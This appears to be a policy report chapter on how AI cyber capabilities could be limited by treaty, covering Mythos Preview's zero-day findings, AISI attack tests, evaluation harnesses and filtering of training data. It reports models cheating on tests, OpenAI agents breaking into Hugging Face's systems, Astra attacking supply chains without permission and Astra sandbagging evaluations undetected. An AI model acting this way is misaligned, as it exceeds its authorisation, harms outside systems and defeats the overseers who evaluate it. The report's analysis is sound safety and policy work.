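A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw, and a patch is a fix for it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find zero-days in all the major operating systems and web browsers and write exploits for them when a user told it to. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

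Outsiders could check little of this at the time. More than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which will let readers confirm later that it had those reports in April. Security contractors paid by Anthropic, which sells the model, reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them.

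Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and add that the same improvements made the model better at patching. This does not rule out indirect training, since finding bugs is part of ordinary programming and developers train models heavily on programming. That overlap strengthens the case against listing the skill as a separate capability, because a developer who wanted to leave it out would have had to hold back much of what makes the model useful to programmers.

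The change was also fast. In March 2026 Anthropic described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them." Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181. The test used a version of Firefox without some of its usual defences, so the counts don't measure the danger to real users. Still, a negotiator who had decent grounds for classifying AI flaw-finding as defensive in March would no longer have had them a month later.

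Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, so more searching could explain much of the rise. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, received five findings from the model, of which only one was a real flaw, and it was of low severity.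 The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

Defenders use exploits too, so a treaty that allowed flaw-finding but banned exploit-writing might hinder them as well as attackers. Such a treaty would draw a clearer line than any the delegates drew at Geneva, and it would ban the capability that most concerned Anthropic, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). But a company with a thousand reports of possible flaws needs to know which are real, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Claude Mythos Preview raised so few false alarms. The network company Cloudflare and the security firm Palo Alto Networks also used the model to see which minor flaws could combine into a serious one, which helped them decide what to fix first.

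### A race between patching and attack

Suppose the model finds a flaw in software that runs a power grid. The utility can use the finding to fix the flaw, and a foreign intelligence service can use the same finding to break into the system. The effect depends on who has the finding and who acts first.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by choosing who got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and for more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

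Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity ("serious" below). Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results:

| Serious flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
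| Real and serious, among those checked | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Across all severities, too, few of the disclosed flaws were known to have a patch. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, relays the company's running count of 1,596 flaws disclosed in 281 projects, 97 of them with a known patch. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has questioned whether the findings are as severe as the model rated them.

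Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were early in the 90 days they conventionally get before a finder publishes a flaw, some patch flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code move faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and business customers using a weaker Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 in three weeks.

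Publishing a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, so attackers can exploit that flaw against users who haven't installed the patch yet. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, but Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did it much faster.

This changes where a defender should spend money. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares a defender who can invest only in discovery with one who can also invest in faster response. When attacks are very cheap, the second defender does best by putting every extra dollar into response. Compared with discovery alone, this cuts the expected time an attacker spends inside the system from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. When attacks cost twice as much, the second defender does best by investing in both. The chance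 of a break-in stays at 0.58, but the attacker's expected time inside falls from 0.58 to 0.25. These figures depend on the model's parameters, but the benefit of faster response fits what the Glasswing partners encountered.

### When both sides get the tool

Restricting access cannot last indefinitely, so a negotiator also has to consider what happens when attackers and defenders both have such a model. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), published nearly seven years before Mythos Preview, examined how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. Earlier writers had often treated the balance as a fixed ratio, as if an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defence must need $6 million to beat a $2 million one.

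In their model of software flaws, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, and the chance of that is 1 − *D*/*N*. The expected number of zero-days the attacker ends up with is therefore

*S* = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*), for *A* and *D* no greater than *N*.

The table below describes a system with 100 flaws and two sides that always make equal efforts. The second row follows from the formula. The third adds a patching delay that is not in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

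| Flaws found by each side | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days left for the attacker | 9 | 19 | 25 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| Usable flaws if defenders patch 14% of what they find | 10 | 24 | 46 | 67 | 79 | 86 |

Doubling both sides' efforts from 25 to 50 helps the attacker, but doubling them again leaves the attacker with no flaws to exploit. At low levels of effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker has many that the defender missed, but at high levels the defender has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a front that the attacker can exploit, and larger armies fill those gaps. They think it may hold for drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. Giving both sides a better tool can therefore favour attack in one year and defence in another, even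 if what the tool does stays the same.

The model makes three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, programmers add no new flaws, and doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that relaxing the first or third does not change the basic pattern. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender gains, which could matter a good deal if both use similar AI models. Relaxing the second matters more, because defence then wins in the long run only if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

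The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but Anthropic's figures show that most known flaws can remain unpatched. On May 22, 75 of 530 serious open-source flaws had been patched, or about 14 percent, and the third row of the table uses this rate. At that rate, the effect never turns towards defence, and the attacker keeps gaining until both sides have found every flaw. The same is true for any patching rate below one half. The rate has probably risen since that early count, but the calculation suggests that whether the effect favours attack or defence may depend more on the maintainers' workload than on the AI model's skill.

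Workloads differ widely between defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) concentrates on "trailing-edge" organizations, which lag behind in security, and contrasts them with firms willing to pay for the best defences. It notes that attackers already have more flaws available than they can exploit. If so, a tool that makes exploitation easier could hurt a hospital running old software while making Microsoft safer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that a single definition of the cyber balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable. Harvard's Belfer Center has published a similar warning that the balance makes sense only for specific operations and goals, between specific adversaries.

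Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately leave out the advantage of moving first, which matters most in a crisis between nuclear powers. Governments store zero-days for later use, and Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, used four. A stored zero-day is worthless once the other side patches it, so a state that sees its rival patching quickly may decide to use those it has left. Good defence could therefore add to the pressure to strike early. But a state that has secured its own command network has less to fear from waiting. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer presumably varies with how much each side's nuclear forces depend on vulnerable networks.

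### A 32-step attack and a sudden result

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. Scores also depend on the test set-up, particularly how much computation testers allow.

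AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same test in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. The newer version had the same name, so a treaty that listed models by name would not have reflected the change.

Researchers have argued for years about results like this. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appear only in larger language models and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Marking a sum right or wrong, for example, gives a model no credit for getting most of the digits. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, performance rose much more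 smoothly.

Schaeffer's point applies well to a long attack, which usually fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose a task has 32 steps, each with the same chance of success, and the first failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is the chance of success on one step, raised to the 32nd power.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
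| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72.5% | 27 |

As reliability per step rises from 90 to 98 percent, the average number of steps completed rises less than threefold, but the chance of finishing rises about fifteenfold. By the same calculation, succeeding 3 times in 10 requires 96.3 percent reliability per step, and succeeding 6 times in 10 requires 98.4 percent. An improvement of about two percentage points would therefore be enough to double the success rate.

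The calculation assumes that success or failure at one step doesn't affect the chances at the next. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a single hard one can stop every attempt. A model can also retry a failed step until its budget runs out. If some attempts go well throughout and others go badly throughout, more of them will finish than the average reliability suggests. AISI's results fit the calculation only loosely. A reliability of 96.3 percent implies an average of 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies that about one attempt in five should have succeeded, but none of its ten did. With so few attempts, chance could account for both gaps.

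A treaty negotiator who tracked only completed attacks would have seen no successes from the best model in February 2026, three in April and six soon afterwards. The average number of steps gave more warning. Testers can forecast better still by measuring many tasks of different lengths. AISI does this to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

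The difference between the November and February estimates matters over the life of a negotiation. AISI estimated the length at 16 minutes for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over two years of talks, that would grow to about two hours under the November estimate and about nine under the February one. A treaty limit based on the November estimate would have been out of date before anyone signed it. Forecasters could still see that the skill was coming, though not in which month it would cross a given line. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, points out that models were already showing sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 marked a notable jump.

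### What the head start was worth

Restricted access may only postpone the trouble, because other companies will build similar models and some will release them. Anthropic agrees with much of this. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on June 2, 2026, it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the programme.

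At least one competitor arrived sooner. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Epoch AI still puts the version that Anthropic gave its partners well ahead at writing exploits. It also reports the sceptics' observation that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. This is mildly reassuring, but less severe attacks would not count as a catastrophe, and successful intrusions can stay hidden for a long time. Access restrictions can also fail. *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm SingerLewak, mentions a report of unauthorized access involving an outside vendor, though the details were still unconfirmed in late April.

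So the objection is right that Anthropic gained a delay, probably of months. But a delay has value if defenders patch during it. Mozilla and other large vendors fixed many flaws, while many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software had barely started when GPT-5.5 appeared. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the head start moved only some defenders past the turning point.

Anthropic has since moved from restricting a model to restricting what different users can do with it. In June it released one new model in two forms (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with added safeguards against cyber and biological tasks, and Claude Mythos 5 was the more restricted form. The US government at one point issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both. In September Anthropic decided that the next general version, Fable 5.1, would let every user look for flaws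 in source code but still block riskier requests. On October 6 it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks for those it has vetted. The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws would be hard to write into a treaty on capabilities, but it works tolerably well as a rule about which users may make which requests.

A foreign government has less reason to find this reassuring. The launch partners were American organizations, and Anthropic said in its April announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Anthropic also disclosed that it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive uses with American officials. A rival could accept that every partner was only patching its own software and still worry about what those officials planned to do with the model. Anthropic sets the access rules, and the rival cannot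 inspect them.

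## How the measured abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra change with the test

A treaty limit on a skill such as exploit-writing would have to specify how much of that skill is allowed. Missile negotiators could base their limits on flight tests. AI models are tested too, but in 2026 the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra varied widely depending on choices the testers made.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

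In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a person. It is not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

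The result depended on how METR treated cheating, by which it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
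|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

To see how one set of runs can produce such different answers, suppose a model attempts 16-hour tasks ten times. It solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent (four out of seven) if the tester discards the cheating runs, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The first method puts the horizon below 16 hours, and the other two put it above. The runs METR discarded included all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the 71-hour estimate has an upper bound of more than five years of full-time work.

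METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring how much legitimate software work a model can do. A general worried about break-ins might prefer the opposite rule, because a model that exploits a bug in its test environment to get the answer has shown a skill that an intruder needs.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment is probably sound, but a rival government would have to trust both METR and OpenAI to accept it.

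Other testers have the same problem. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found cheating by all five models it examined on cyber tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

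### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports both that score and one of 62.7 percent.

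The two scores come from different harnesses. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much inference compute the model uses for reasoning.

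| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning effort. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

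*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar effect with the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3 percent on the public games in the official harness and 38.3 percent once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. Without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support this explanation.

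ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, so neither harness is the correct one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, so Astra is clearly better. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 percent on the Standard harness with Astra's 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did so.

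A treaty limit depends on models' absolute scores as well as their ranking. If governments banned models that scored above 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra's legality would depend on which of the two harnesses was used to test it.

Scores for breaking into networks also depend on the test conditions. In the 32-step simulated attack, AISI found that models completed more steps as it raised the budget, up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), points out that extra reasoning makes it harder to know what a model can do, since many tasks that are impossible at low effort become possible with enough computing power. A model that fails a test might therefore have passed with a larger budget.

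### One set of weights, two systems

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for the public and Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users.

Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the safeguards triggered throughout its cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the same model produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a version of Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer defences.

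The safeguards also seem to affect ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, the same weights scored 60.9 percent as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8 percent as Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's score.

Anthropic also has to decide which requests mostly help defenders. It lets Fable 5.1 search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. This is a sensible rule of thumb because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Anthropic accepts, though, that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs.

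OpenAI divided access to Astra in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported plans for a broadly available version whose safeguards might block even legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. A programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards), Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 percent. OpenAI places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky, so two people can send Astra the same request and get different answers.

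Outside testers sometimes get a version of a model that the public cannot use. For a cyber evaluation in July 2026, AISI had a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. In a separate evaluation, published in September, AISI found that in simulations Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

A rival government would reasonably care most about what a model can do without safeguards, since anyone who controls the weights can remove the safeguards. This suggests that a treaty could classify a model by the most it can do under the best conditions anyone can devise. OpenAI already tries to classify its models in roughly this way.

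### How OpenAI decides that a capability is critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the strongest evidence that capabilities can be sorted by danger. It tracks three kinds, with two thresholds for each: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose capabilities that could plausibly cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capability also had to be measurable, and the harm had to be impossible with existing tools and either immediate or irreparable.

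| | High cyber capability | Critical cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Without human help, develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems; or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
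| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, and have strong safeguards before releasing it or using it widely inside the company | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

The framework addresses much of the measurement problem by having OpenAI test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best harness available, because an attacker would look for those conditions. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Automated tests have preset warning levels, but a group of OpenAI leaders makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence.

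OpenAI also acts before it is certain. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning as if every new model might reach High. Its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 to 76 percent between August and November. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

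OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that were made public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it and used two zero-days that it found during the test. In tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the machine running it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also found that Astra scored 63 percent on the easiest group of real-world hacking tasks, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

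Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the possible Critical rating as reasons for caution. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, after concluding that its safeguards were sufficient.

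OpenAI wrote the standard, applied it and judged its own compliance. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18, when Astra was already under suspicion, that the company had not finished rewriting it. The classification still changed what OpenAI did with a valuable product.

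Different developers' labels are hard to compare, however. Anthropic has two cyber tiers and puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower one. To reach the upper tier, a model must be able to conduct cyber operations completely by itself, use new offensive methods, adapt, and remain in a network. A model that could write zero-day exploits alone but not manage a whole operation might be Critical by OpenAI's definition and still fall in Anthropic's lower tier.

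### Why a dangerous capability may not be a destabilizing one

OpenAI sets its thresholds by how much harm a model could enable, and it takes precautions when a model crosses one. Judging stability means predicting how a rival will respond, which depends on both sides' forces and beliefs.

The state in the earlier example expects to lose 80 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, so it holds back until it is 80 percent sure of an attack. If it came to believe that the enemy could use a model like Astra to block its launch orders, it could no longer count on retaliating and might expect to lose 200 by being struck first. It would then strike if it were only 40 percent sure of an attack, even if its belief about Astra were wrong. Another state, whose missile submarines could retaliate without the vulnerable network, would not have this reason to change its threshold, although Astra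 would be Critical in both cases.

Some capabilities could do great harm without affecting nuclear stability much. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Terrorists could kill thousands of people with such help, but it would not give one nuclear power an obvious reason to fire first at another.

Capabilities that aren't on OpenAI's list could also affect stability. Pruet and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up research on undersea sensing, which could make missile submarines easier to find. Leaving this out is reasonable for a framework that OpenAI designed to prevent mass casualties and enormous economic damage, but it means negotiators could not simply adopt the list.

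In the framework, OpenAI comes closest to assessing stability when it warns that High cyber capability might upset the current balance between attack and defence. But that warning is about the number and scale of malicious attacks, and more cybercrime would not necessarily make governments more afraid of a first strike.

A defender of capability limits could fairly reply that a sufficiently skilled model would threaten any rival. If a model could reliably disable almost every military command network, differences in posture would matter much less, and a harm threshold set at that level would be close to a stability threshold. That possibility is a reason to keep measuring. But OpenAI's published evidence for the Critical rating concerns browsers and operating systems, and gives little indication of whether Astra could stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

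Even where OpenAI has classified a capability, it mostly controls how the capability is used. Astra kept its cyber skills, but OpenAI restricted who could use them and how. OpenAI says in the framework that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. It also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided OpenAI stays more protective than that developer and overall risk does not meaningfully rise. OpenAI's precautions can therefore change in response to competitors, even if its own model stays the same.

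### What rivals would have to reveal in a joint test

Two rival governments could agree on a harness, a budget and a rule about cheating, then test both countries' models the same way. ARC Prize's Standard harness shows that this can produce fair comparisons. But neither army would have to use the agreed harness in a war. A limit based on the Standard harness would have missed more than a third of what Astra could score, so the rivals would want to test each other's models in the best harness available.

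METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows roughly how much access this would take. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its harness, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and information about incidents inside the company. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. A rival government is unlikely to accept that condition and would probably ask for more access than METR received.

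| What a rival would want | Why | What the owner would risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model without safeguards | Safeguards lower the score | Giving the rival use of its most dangerous version |
| The owner's best harness | A generic harness can lower the score | Revealing engineering methods |
| The model's raw reasoning | It can expose cheating or deliberate failure | Giving the rival material for training a copy |
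| Training and monitoring records | They could show whether the owner taught the model to fail | Revealing how it builds its models |

Anthropic has added protections against copying by distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's output. It says distillers do this on an industrial scale and that one known technique extracted Claude's reasoning.

Deliberate failure may be the hardest problem. A government that wanted to stay under a limit could instruct or train its model to do badly on the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognized the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade OpenAI's monitors, could underperform in evaluations without detection. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and a treaty inspector would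 have to worry that a model's owner had done the same. OpenAI missed the underperformance despite having full access to its own model, so a foreign inspector with less access would be unlikely to do better.

The tests would also create problems. If the rivals published the tasks, developers could train their models on them, which is why OpenAI needed a new set of flaws for Astra. If one side kept its tasks secret, the other would have to trust that they were fair. The most relevant task would be an attack on a realistic copy of a military command network, but supplying the copy would show the rival how to attack the original.

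AISI's work is the best evidence that one government can test another country's models under demanding conditions. But Britain is an ally of the United States, and AISI's findings about Astra do not limit what the American armed forces may build. Rivals can already test each other's public products without permission, but safeguards block many of the abilities they would most want to measure.

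## Removing biological knowledge from a general-purpose model

Safeguards hide a model's abilities without removing them, so a rival would want to test the model with the safeguards off. A developer could instead try to build a model that never acquires a dangerous ability. If that works, it weakens the claim that general-purpose models cannot be sorted. START II could single out multiple-warhead missiles because limiting them did not affect anything else. If developers can leave out one skill and keep the rest, negotiators could limit that skill in the same way.

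CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a European policy brief, questions whether such lists can work for AI. Controls on dual-use goods depend on identifying specific uses, which it describes as inherently difficult for a general-purpose technology. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to remove knowledge of a subject from a model, mostly in biology and medicine.

### How filtering works

A language model learns facts from its training text, so the simplest way to keep a fact out is to remove the text that teaches it. The developer defines the unwanted subject and uses a classifier to score how likely each training document is to belong to it. The developer then discards every document above a chosen score and trains the model from scratch on the rest. A lower cut-off removes more of the hazardous text, but also more ordinary science. To judge the result, researchers train a second model on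 the unfiltered text and compare the two. The filtered model should do much worse on the removed subject and about as well on everything else.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters (another word for weights), each trained on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, which made up 8 to 9 percent of the collection. Their strong filter discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and cleared nearly half. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

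O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model could not compare the choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading.

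Anthropic published a weaker result in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a "medium" model of unspecified size. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing scores 25. They call this a 33 percent reduction because they count only the margin over guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, so the experiment gives better evidence for the lack of side effects than for how much filtering can remove.

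### What happens as models grow

Experiments in 2026 tested whether filtering works better or worse in larger models. The largest language models tested were smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the results show a trend among small models but don't establish whether it holds for frontier models.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology, a closely related field. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a model can learn from a few medical lines on an otherwise harmless page, much as GPT-2 picked up some French from stray phrases in English pages. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering,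 the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology. Token filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But the trend comes from comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues caution that in absolute terms their bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. A treaty that set a fixed limit on biological skill would depend on the absolute level, so filtered models could eventually exceed the limit as they get bigger.

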